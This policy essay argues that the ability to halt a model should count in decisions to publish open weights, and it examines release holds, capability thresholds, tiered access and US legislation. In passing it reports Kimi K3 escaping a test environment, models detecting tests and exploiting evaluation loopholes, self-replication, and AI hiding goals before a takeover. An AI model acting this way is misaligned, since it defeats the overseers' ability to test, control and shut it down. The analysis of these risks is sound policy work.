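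A total halt would put every defender in Hugging Face's position, and most of them have less hardware. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for a small company to analyze such an attack. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers. Their combined 512 GB of memory would hold the model at 4 bits per parameter. A company without such machines would have to rent hardware, which would be impossible if the halt had also shut down data centers.

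## Whether lost halt capacity should count in a decision to release weights

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before knowing whether an emergency will come, or what kind. That means judging how much the ability to halt the model is worth, even though the developer will probably never use it. Losing that ability will do no harm if nobody ever needs to halt the model, but if a halt turns out to be the only way to limit the damage, the developer will no longer be able to carry one out.

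### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it next month, but a developer that publishes it can't take it back.

Losing the ability to halt a model matters mainly because people keep learning about the model after its release. If the developer knew everything about it on release day, it would publish a harmless model, withhold a dangerous one, and never need to reverse the decision. British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, and Moonshot released the weights four days later, according to Forkast. The model's escape from Frontier Security's test environment came to light only in August, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The discovery was fairly minor, but Moonshot couldn't have withdrawn the model even if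 it had been serious.

More testing before release would help, but testing well may be getting harder. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The more problems testing might have missed, the more a developer should value being able to stop the model later.

A rough calculation shows how to put a price on that power. All the numbers are invented:

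- There is a 2% chance that, within a year of release, somebody discovers that the model can cause grave harm.
- The harm would cost $50 billion if nobody could stop the model.
- A halt would prevent 60% of it if the model were still closed, allowing for halts that come too late.

Value of halt capacity = 0.02 × $50 billion × 0.6 = $600 million

Leaving other costs aside, the developer should publish the weights only if that would bring at least $600 million more in benefits than offering the same model as a hosted service. If publishing would bring an extra $1 billion, it is still the right decision, even though the lost halt capacity counts against it.

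The result depends heavily on the chance of discovering a grave danger. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 2%, halt capacity is worth only $30 million. Nobody can estimate the chance well, but a developer that leaves halt capacity out of its decision in effect values it at zero.

### One more release among many

A developer can reply that its release makes almost no difference if an equally capable open-weight model is already public. An attacker who can't get the new model will use the earlier one. Keeping the new model private also wouldn't let anyone halt every system of that capability, because that became impossible when the earlier one was released.

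This is an argument from marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 survey, describes a high-level consensus on judging the risks of openness this way. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise calls the added risk minimal if a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is available.

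OpenAI used this reasoning when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers explain that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm the models could add beyond existing technology, because OpenAI could not meaningfully intervene afterward. They compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, among others. On a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, but Zhang notes that leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add some new biological capabilities.

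The argument is sound for a model that only matches what is already public. But many people who make it also compare the new model with closed models, which is the wrong comparison for halt capacity. Suppose a closed model can already write a certain kind of exploit. A new open-weight model with the same ability may add little to everyday crime, since some criminals will have got past the closed model's safeguards. But the closed model's developer can switch it off, whereas nobody can switch off the new one, so the release removes all halt capacity at that level.

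The argument is also weaker for a series of releases than for a single one. In the government tests, Kimi K3 got six steps further through the simulated attack on average than GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model for cyber tasks, according to TechInformed. Suppose six developers had instead each released a model that got one step further than the last. Each could have truthfully said that its model added very little, but together they would have raised the capability of models that nobody can shut down by as much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

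Some developer has to be the first to release weights at each new level of capability, and that developer can't say that an equally capable model was already public. At any time, the best open-weight model determines which capabilities would remain available after a halt.

A release by the leading developer costs less if a competitor would soon have published an equally good model anyway. In the example above, if the competitor would have done so three months later, and the danger is equally likely to emerge in any month, the release costs a quarter of $600 million, or $150 million. But the release may help the competitor catch up sooner, by letting it study the published weights and train on the model's answers. And if two developers each expect the other to publish first, both may publish earlier than either would have alone.

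Whether a model leads also depends on the hardware it needs. A model well behind the best open-weight model can still be the best one that runs on a home computer. Publishing it would then reduce what a government could stop by shutting down data centers.

### Amazon Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, four weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Amazon's announcement (2026) lists results on nine public benchmarks, and K3.1 Pro did better on eight. An attacker who wanted the most capable open-weight model already had a better choice, so the marginal argument seems to apply almost perfectly to Ergo.

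Amazon's private tests make this less clear. Ergo scored 65.4 on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, against 58.6 for K3.1 Pro, and 20.5 on very long tasks, against 13.1. Amazon considers these its most objective tests because it kept their data out of training, though it has an interest in the result. If the results are accurate, Ergo became the best open model at long, independent software work, an ability that matters for an agent acting without supervision. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 on the same long tasks. If the danger level for such work is anywhere near the frontier, Ergo falls well short of it, and releasing Ergo didn't affect the ability to halt the models that have reached it.

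Ergo might also have flaws of its own. Suppose its agents steal passwords under certain conditions. A company that runs Ergo because it doesn't want a Chinese model would be at risk whether or not K3.1 Pro was already public. Amazon could fix or withdraw a hosted model, but not every released copy of Ergo. The marginal argument therefore works better for misuse, where an attacker picks the best model available, than for misalignment, which may differ from one model to the next. If a tenth of the danger in the earlier example came from flaws specific to the model, publishing it would still cost $60 million in lost halt capacity, however many equally capable models were already public.

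Kimi K3.1 Pro is the harder case because it became the most capable open-weight model. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, two points more than Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. By December 3, 29 days after Moonshot published the weights, no other open-weight model had matched K3.1 Pro's general score, so without the release, halt capacity at that level would have lasted at least 29 days longer.

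Moonshot did consider what its release would add. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." It therefore removed security-related data from the model's training. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code and a short hint. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

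| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

DeepSeek's model is also open-weight. On these figures, removing the data took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it at writing exploits, so Moonshot took the open lead only in general ability. That would be a small but real gain for halt capacity. But nobody outside Moonshot has checked the results, and other people can try to train the missing skills back in. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody at Moonshot had deliberately taught the model to hack. The ability had grown along with its general training, which suggests that it would not be very hard to restore.

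Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Releasing weights only when this is true would preserve some halt capacity, because halting those stronger closed models would leave nothing equally capable in public hands. But the limit rises whenever closed developers release something better. Moonshot could follow this rule and still publish a model above the danger level, once closed models above that level had been public for three months.

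### What users gain when nobody can switch a model off

Whoever can halt a model has power over everyone who relies on it. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the institute's director, James Landay, describes the June order against Anthropic as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute. A German hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't face that risk.

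An organization that runs released weights itself also doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise prices, change the model or close the organization's account. Landay calls a closed frontier model "the ultimate walled garden," because customers can't take their data and their history with the model elsewhere. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander contrasts a future in which people are free yeomen with one in which they are corporate serfs, and thinks there are fewer and harder ways to stay free without open weights.

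These benefits come from the same property that makes a halt impossible. A developer that counts users' independence in favor of publishing should therefore count the lost halt capacity against it. Any estimate of that capacity's value should also subtract the expected harm from mistaken or abusive halts. Suppose, in the earlier example, that there is also a 5% chance that a government wrongly halts the hosted model, costing users $4 billion. The expected cost is $200 million, which reduces the net value of halt capacity from $600 million to $400 million. If wrongful halts were likely enough, the net value would be negative, and governments' inability to halt a released model would be a reason to publish.

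One reason to keep the power to halt is that a government can lift a halt it regrets, as the United States did after less than three weeks in June, whereas nobody can undo a release. But a government that switched off a model to silence its opponents would have little reason to switch it back on.

Users can get much of this protection from models that are already public. If Washington cut off access to closed models tomorrow, the German hospital could switch to K3.1 Pro even if Amazon had never published Ergo. So by the marginal argument, a further release has smaller benefits as well as smaller risks. Competition is partly an exception, since each new model gives customers another choice. Amazon says Ergo finishes the company's internal software tasks in about two-thirds of the time K3.1 Pro takes, at about 10% lower cost.

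Open weights also help outside research, because researchers can examine and retrain a model without asking its developer. Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, thinks it is hard to overstate how much open weights help by spreading power and enabling safety research. Landay agrees that they are progress but considers them inadequate for science, because outsiders still can't see what data a model was trained on or why it behaves as it does. Mowshowitz relays Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that developers could give selected researchers full access to the weights without putting them online. That would keep most of the halt capacity, but the weights could leak, and the developer would choose who gets access.

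Mowshowitz also uses freedom as an argument against release. If open-weight models become dangerous enough, he expects governments to monitor and control what people do with their computers, and he thinks people would have stayed much freer if nobody had released the models. This argument is strong against publishing a model that helps people make a pathogen but weak against publishing one that helps them write software, because it depends on how dangerous the models become.

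### The July 2026 letter and the replies to it

The main public dispute about open weights in 2026 began when the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Microsoft's industry letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. When Microsoft closed the list, it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, and also Google and OpenAI, whose main models are closed. OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because, two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it and Anthropic as sharing a position against open-model advocates. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

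The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, increase competition and give customers control over their own data and systems. They acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find and fix weaknesses.

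They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." That standard is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but with published weights, the first demonstrated harm may come from a model that nobody can withdraw.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called ones without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defense would take years, as COVID-19 vaccines did.

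Amodei also pointed out that developers cannot withdraw weights once they have released them. He wants to use the mandatory tests he proposes to determine whether open models are riskier, instead of deciding that in advance. But tests can only show what a model does when it is tested. They can't measure the value of being able to respond to what people discover later. Two models with identical test results therefore carry different risks if the developer can withdraw only one of them.

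Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that rules on open models could entrench the largest companies. Mowshowitz points out that, among the signatories, Nvidia sells more chips if models are cheap and plentiful, and companies like Google lost nothing by signing. He also objects to the comparison with open-source software. Many people can read a program's code and find its faults, but he thinks this mostly doesn't carry over to weights. He considers frontier open-weight models impossible to make safe, because anyone can easily remove their safeguards, though he accepts that some people may think the risk worthwhile.

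Casper took a position between these in a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, arguing that such models are enormously beneficial and that people should manage their risks. He had found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had deliberately stripped of safeguards. The usual protections fail after a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at best. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better. In one biology experiment, it made a model about ten times as resistant to retraining as earlier methods had. The paper behind the talk, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

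Neither these authors nor Alexander discusses halt capacity as a separate consideration in deciding whether to release a model, but all of them mention something close to it. The signatories write about lost control, Amodei about weights that nobody can withdraw, Casper about models that spread permanently, and Alexander about AI "outside centralized control." Mowshowitz comes closest, though in his comments on the AI Kill Switch Act, where he says that open-weight models in effect get special treatment for being unsafe in this way.

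The omission matters because a developer who releases weights loses several powers of control at once but could replace one without replacing the others. Casper's data removal might make up for some of the lost power to enforce safeguards, but it does not replace the power to stop a model when the safeguards have failed.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander is neutral about open weights, mostly for political reasons, although he doubts that they can last. He thinks governments hate preparing for a disaster but are eager to respond, or overreact, once one has begun. Campaigning for early action uses up goodwill, so he would do it only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

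By this test, he would let criminals' use of open-weight models continue. He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage, followed by panic and a ban. But he allows that supporters of open weights might be right and defenders might cope. Because the potential benefits are large, he thinks the supporters deserve the chance to try.

Alexander's advice is for campaigners with limited influence, and it doesn't settle what a developer should do. Moonshot or Amazon can keep its weights private without persuading a government. A developer could agree with Alexander that nobody should campaign for a ban this year and still decide that its own next model is too risky to publish.

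Waiting for a warning also works better when someone can still act on it. A government can halt a closed model that causes the first small disaster, but the ban Alexander expects wouldn't stop open-weight models that people already have. How much this matters depends on how capable the best open-weight model is when the warning comes. If that model can steal money but can't help make a pathogen, his plan may work well. The plan gets riskier each time a new release becomes the most capable open-weight model.

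Alexander himself raises the objection that a misaligned AI might not cause a small disaster before attempting a takeover, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready. He therefore thinks preparations against a takeover can't wait for such a disaster, but he doesn't apply this reasoning to open weights, because he relies on aligned closed models to give warning.

Without that warning, the first sign of trouble might come from researchers who find hidden goals in a model that had behaved well for a year. The developer could switch off a closed model that afternoon, but if the weights were open, the researchers could only publish a warning and hope that everyone running the model stopped.

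The rogue agents of 2026 give some reason to expect earlier warnings. They posted their plans on public websites and set off alarms, so they either weren't trying very hard to hide or weren't good at it. But any agents that hid successfully would be missing from the record.

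## Release rules that would preserve some power to halt

A developer could wait a fixed time before publishing a finished model, publish only models that test below some level of capability, or expand access to a model in stages. Any of these rules would keep it possible to halt some models in an emergency for longer. But one equally capable public model is enough to defeat the rules, so they work much better if every leading open-weight developer follows them.

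### Release holds

A release hold is a fixed period when a developer keeps a finished model's weights private before publishing them. The developer can sell access to the model as a hosted service in the meantime. If somebody finds something alarming during the hold, the developer can still fix the model, withdraw it or cancel the release. If problems are equally likely to come to light in any month of a model's first year, half of them would appear during a six-month hold, while the developer can still halt the model.

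Open-weight developers sometimes do this briefly for their own reasons. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to users 11 days before it published the weights. Mozilla's September 2026 chart of leading models had a separate label for weights that a developer had promised but not yet published.

Suppose open-weight developers trail the frontier by four months and publish each model as soon as they finish it. If all of them adopt a six-month hold, the lag grows to ten months:

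4 months to match the frontier + 6 months of waiting = 10 months

The change takes six months to complete, because models that are already public stay public.

A hold could make a halt much more useful. Say the frontier passes the danger level in January and governments halt it in March. Without a hold, open-weight developers publish an equally dangerous model in May, two months after the halt. With a six-month hold, they still finish the model in May but don't publish it until November, eight months after the halt. The hold also stays the same length if developers speed up. If they worked twice as fast after the halt began, they would publish one month after it without a hold and seven months after it with one.

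The lag depends on which developer publishes first. If the leading open-weight developer declines to join, the lag stays near four months however many others wait. If the leader joins but a competitor six months behind the frontier doesn't, the lag grows by only two months, to six, and the leader probably loses some users to the competitor. Few companies would accept that for long, so a voluntary hold is likely to collapse unless nearly everyone joins. Governments could require a hold instead, but every country with a leading open-weight developer would have to do so.

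A hold is fairly easy to check because it depends on a date and not on anyone's judgment of how dangerous the model is. This also means that harmless models have to wait as long as dangerous ones. The rule has to define when the hold begins. Outsiders can see when a developer first offered the model to customers, but not when it finished training.

The hold could also run out during an emergency. In the example above, the dangerous model becomes public in November whether or not anyone has solved the problem that led to the halt. A better rule would pause the countdown to release for every held model as soon as a halt began.

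### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold bars developers from publishing models that can do some specified thing, such as copy themselves to new machines and keep running there, or carry out AI research without human help. Developers may publish models below the threshold immediately. They must keep models above it private for as long as the rule lasts, so governments could still halt every model with that ability, whereas a hold only delays the loss of that power.

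The decision depends on a test result, so it matters who runs the test and who sets the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes what happened when each company set its own threshold. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. The index didn't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its score suggests. But if R1 was equally dangerous, Anthropic's caution had not preserved any power to halt AI at that level of danger.

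Outsiders also have a hard time checking whether a company follows its own rule. Meta had a safety framework when it released the weights of Llama 4, but it published no assessment of the model against that framework and had not committed to publishing one. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had published only a framework for moderating what users type.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss more seriously. It delayed the release in July 2025 and trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous other people could make it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Users soon made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards, the situation OpenAI had tried to simulate.

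Moonshot's policy of not extending the frontier of cyber capability also sets a threshold, but one that moves with the frontier. Unlike a fixed threshold, it can't permanently keep any particular ability from the public.

#### Setting the line low enough

Models can gain abilities after release, so a developer that publishes everything just below the danger level will eventually publish something dangerous. The limit has to allow for later gains and for errors in the test:

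release limit = danger level − later gains − test error

Suppose models become dangerous at 100 points on some test, people can add 8 points after release, and a model's score may be 4 points too low. The limit for release should then be 88. If regulators set it at 100, a developer could publish a model that scores 99, and users could raise it to 107.

Nobody knows in advance how much a model's capabilities will grow after release. Developers can estimate this as OpenAI did, by retraining the model themselves, but they can't try methods that don't exist yet. The error in test results may also grow as models get better at recognizing tests.

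Developers have an incentive to release models that score just under a limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results show how this could happen without dishonesty. Removing security data from its training lowered its score on Moonshot's exploit test from 90.5% to 81.0%. If a rule had set the limit at 85%, Moonshot could have published the model, and anyone who restored the missing skills might have taken it well past the limit. A developer could also publish a model that scores just under the limit and let somebody else publish the training data that pushes it over.

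Self-replication is a natural threshold for withholding a model, because an emergency halt is least likely to work against a model that spreads by itself. But this threshold may come too late, given how often AI systems already replicate themselves in Palisade Research's tests. If a public model can already do so outside a laboratory, withholding the next one won't make it possible to halt the public one. A threshold at autonomous AI research probably leaves more time, since open-weight models still struggle with long, independent work. But this capability is harder to test for, because a model may do most of a researcher's job long before it can do all of it.

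### Tiered access

Under tiered access, a developer lets more people use a model as evidence of its safety accumulates. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue for this as an alternative to treating every model as either open or closed.

Under Özcan and colleagues' proposal, most models could still go straight to public release. A frontier model above a safety threshold would stay restricted, but if it had clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download it. The team compares this with dbGaP, an American database of genetic data, and the UK Biobank, which both check who wants the data and how they will protect it. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some models might never be safe enough to publish, and the team accepts that most of the world might then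 have no access to them.

They don't rank these stages by how well a halt would work, but the differences are large:

| Stage | Who holds the weights | What a halt requires |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Stopping the developer's own machines |
| Hosted service or sandbox | The developer and a few hosting companies | An order to each company |
| Approved downloads | Every approved research group | Reaching each group and checking that it complied |
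| Public release | Anyone | Nobody can do it |

A halt is possible at every stage but the last, though only barely once approved groups can download the weights, because any of them could leak them. If each research group has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 groups and about 87% with 200. Meta's first Llama model leaked after Meta shared it with selected researchers. Sandboxes make leaks much less likely, but they don't suit research that requires full control of the weights.

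The main advantage over a hold is that the developer learns more before making an irreversible decision. While the developer can still withdraw the model, thousands of customers and hundreds of researchers may find problems that its staff missed. A model with unresolved problems can stay at its current stage, because time alone doesn't move it to the next one.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to write the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They think formal international standards, though better in principle, take too long. They suggest that developers could present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model meets a defined standard. The British institute already works on such cases.

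The proposal leaves the hardest question, where to draw the lines, to those institutes. It also needs them to agree, which may not happen. When the proposal was written in 2025, Britain's institute concentrated on frontier models, Singapore's concentrated on particular applications, and the American institute's future was uncertain. If one country's institute approves a public release, the other countries also lose the ability to halt that model.

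A developer also cannot rely on legal terms after release. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the license prohibited. They hope that better technology might eventually make it safe to publish more capable models. One early idea, Deep-Lock, would encrypt the weights so that only people with a key could modify them. If running the model also required a key, a developer might be able to stop issuing keys in an emergency. But anyone who had already unlocked the weights could copy the unlocked version.

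### How SB 1047 treated copies outside a developer's control

California nearly enacted a release threshold in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model and all copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer." This limit made the duty possible to meet, but a company that had published its weights would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

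The bill dealt with public weights through a different rule, which barred a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version of it, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm." Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to test for these risks and explain how its tests accounted for changes people might make after release. Fine-tuned copies generally counted as modified versions, unless the fine-tuning was extensive enough to make the result a new model under the bill.

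SB 1047 also limited the argument that one more release makes no difference. The bill didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, but apparently this exception didn't apply if the only other source was another large AI model. So a developer could have argued that its model only repeated a textbook, but not that a competitor's model already gave the same help.

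The theft, accidental release or escape of weights would have counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have had to report such incidents within 72 hours. The state would have learned from a report that the developer could no longer shut down every copy, though reporting wouldn't have brought the weights back.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Later events support this objection, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would have been below the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations. The state could not have changed that threshold until 2027.

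Another state could try to pass a bill like SB 1047, but Congress may limit what it can require. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A summary Trahan published on November 19, 2026, described a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but no new bill text had followed. A state shutdown rule might survive either version, though SB 1047's audit and incident reporting requirements would probably have conflicted with the original.

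### Open weights under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government a clearer power to order a shutdown than the export rules it used in June 2026, but the Act would probably not apply to a developer that only publishes weights. Under the U.S. House text, a company that earns $500 million a year from a model is a "covered entity" only if it also operates the model, or a system that includes it, and offers it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism."

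A download differs from an interface or a hosted service because the model leaves the company's machines, though a lawyer might still argue that it is a "similar mechanism." A developer that gives the weights away is also unlikely to earn $500 million from them directly. A speaker interviewed by TechTarget called the revenue threshold very high and expected few companies to reach it. The bill separately exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

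Many open-weight developers, including Moonshot, also sell hosted access to their models. If one of them earned $500 million from a model in a year, the bill could apply. The company would then have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the model down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't expressly limit this duty to copies under the company's control. The company would surely argue for that limit, since nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. If a court disagreed, the company could not legally publish the model's weights.

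The bill might also cover a large cloud company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model and earns enough from it. This coverage would be useful in an emergency, because most people rely on data centers to run the largest open-weight models. The government could order the cloud company to stop hosting the model even if the developer was in China.

#### What the secretary could change

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update the bill's definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. The secretary would need to consider how a model's weights "are made available," along with its capabilities, the burden on small businesses and the need to cover work relevant to national security.

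The bill doesn't specify what should follow from this factor, so a secretary could use it either to extend the definition to developers that publish weights or to exempt them. If the definition covered these developers, they could not keep the required ability to shut models down after release, so the rule might amount to a ban on publishing large models. A court could well doubt that Congress meant to impose such a ban through a definition.

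The bill's threshold of $100 million in computing power, measured at American cloud prices, may also need updating. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, roughly what Hyperstack charged, $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours. If training used 40% of each chip's capacity, that would be about 7 × 10^25 operations. Some frontier models could fall below the threshold unless the secretary also counted the experiments and failed attempts that went into developing them.

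#### Penalties, appeals and status

A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules. A company that only just met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so even the smaller penalty could exceed that.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the weights and its records, which would help investigators find out what went wrong.

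The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had occurred. A worrying test result would not be enough, because the bill excludes structured testing. That would delay a halt when a developer had found the danger early.

At the end of November 2026, the bill (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress takes office in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will have more influence over the agenda by then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18.

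### The American debate over a ban

In July 2024, the Biden administration saw no need to restrict open models for the time being, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*. The Trump administration came closer to restricting them. Its Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese developers' models in 2025, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

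After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the president's chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce spent weeks discussing how to respond, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese companies that publish open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

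In public, the industry overwhelmingly opposed a ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the open letter of July 24. Michele Catasta, head of AI at the software company Replit, said a ban would set "an awful precedent" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Amodei also opposed one, calling it protectionist and ineffective. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had privately pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. The two positions are compatible if those restrictions fell short of a ban.

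Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban would reduce the incentive to innovate and would invite retaliation from other countries.

The administration backed off and concentrated on making American models more competitive. As of mid-October, it still had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). By November, officials were considering a milder plan that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen to run its customer service agent. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

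A ban could have ended most legal use of Kimi K3 in American data centers, but not use abroad or on private machines. Even the proposed ban on cloud companies might have had a gap, because a company can host a freely licensed model without doing business with its developer. Disclosure would do even less to help officials stop a model's use, although a list of companies that depend on the model would help them judge what a shutdown would disrupt.

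#### A review that exempts open-weight models

The government set up a voluntary review of new models. An order President Trump signed in June lets officials get access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing these models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) describe in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The framework applies to closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. American open-weight models are exempt, although they might face review later if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to these open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

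If the goal is to preserve the power to halt models, this exemption is backwards, because a review before release matters more for a model that nobody can withdraw. The exemption makes more sense if open-weight models always trail closed ones, because tests of the closed models then give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. But those tests don't reveal faults specific to one open-weight model.

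The framework also depends on companies' cooperation, so it was never likely to cover Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was not the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### Leaks and foreign releases

Waiting longer before publication gives thieves more time to steal the weights. A developer that plans to publish its weights after a six-month hold has less reason to pay for strong security than a closed developer does, because a leak would cost it only a few months of exclusive sales. If someone posts the weights online in the second month, the public loses the remaining four months of the hold. A rule that requires a hold therefore also needs to require strong security until the release date.

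Foreign releases are a bigger problem for American rules. In Raschka's figures for December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, by 177. A six-month hold followed only by American developers would have left the lag that day at 93 days. If Chinese developers alone had followed one, K3.1 Pro would still have been private and the lag would have nearly doubled to about 177 days, assuming no European model beat Ergo.

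The United States has some indirect influence through its new licensing rule for advanced chips in overseas data centers. It could try to require a release hold as a condition of a license. A developer with enough chips in its own country could refuse, and one that accepted might demand that American companies observe the same hold.

China's government might also restrict open releases to protect national interests, as Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025. If it stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models to keep an advantage over foreign rivals, the open-weight lag would grow just as much as if it had done so for safety. But a government with that motive would be less likely to let foreign inspectors check that the weights had stayed private.
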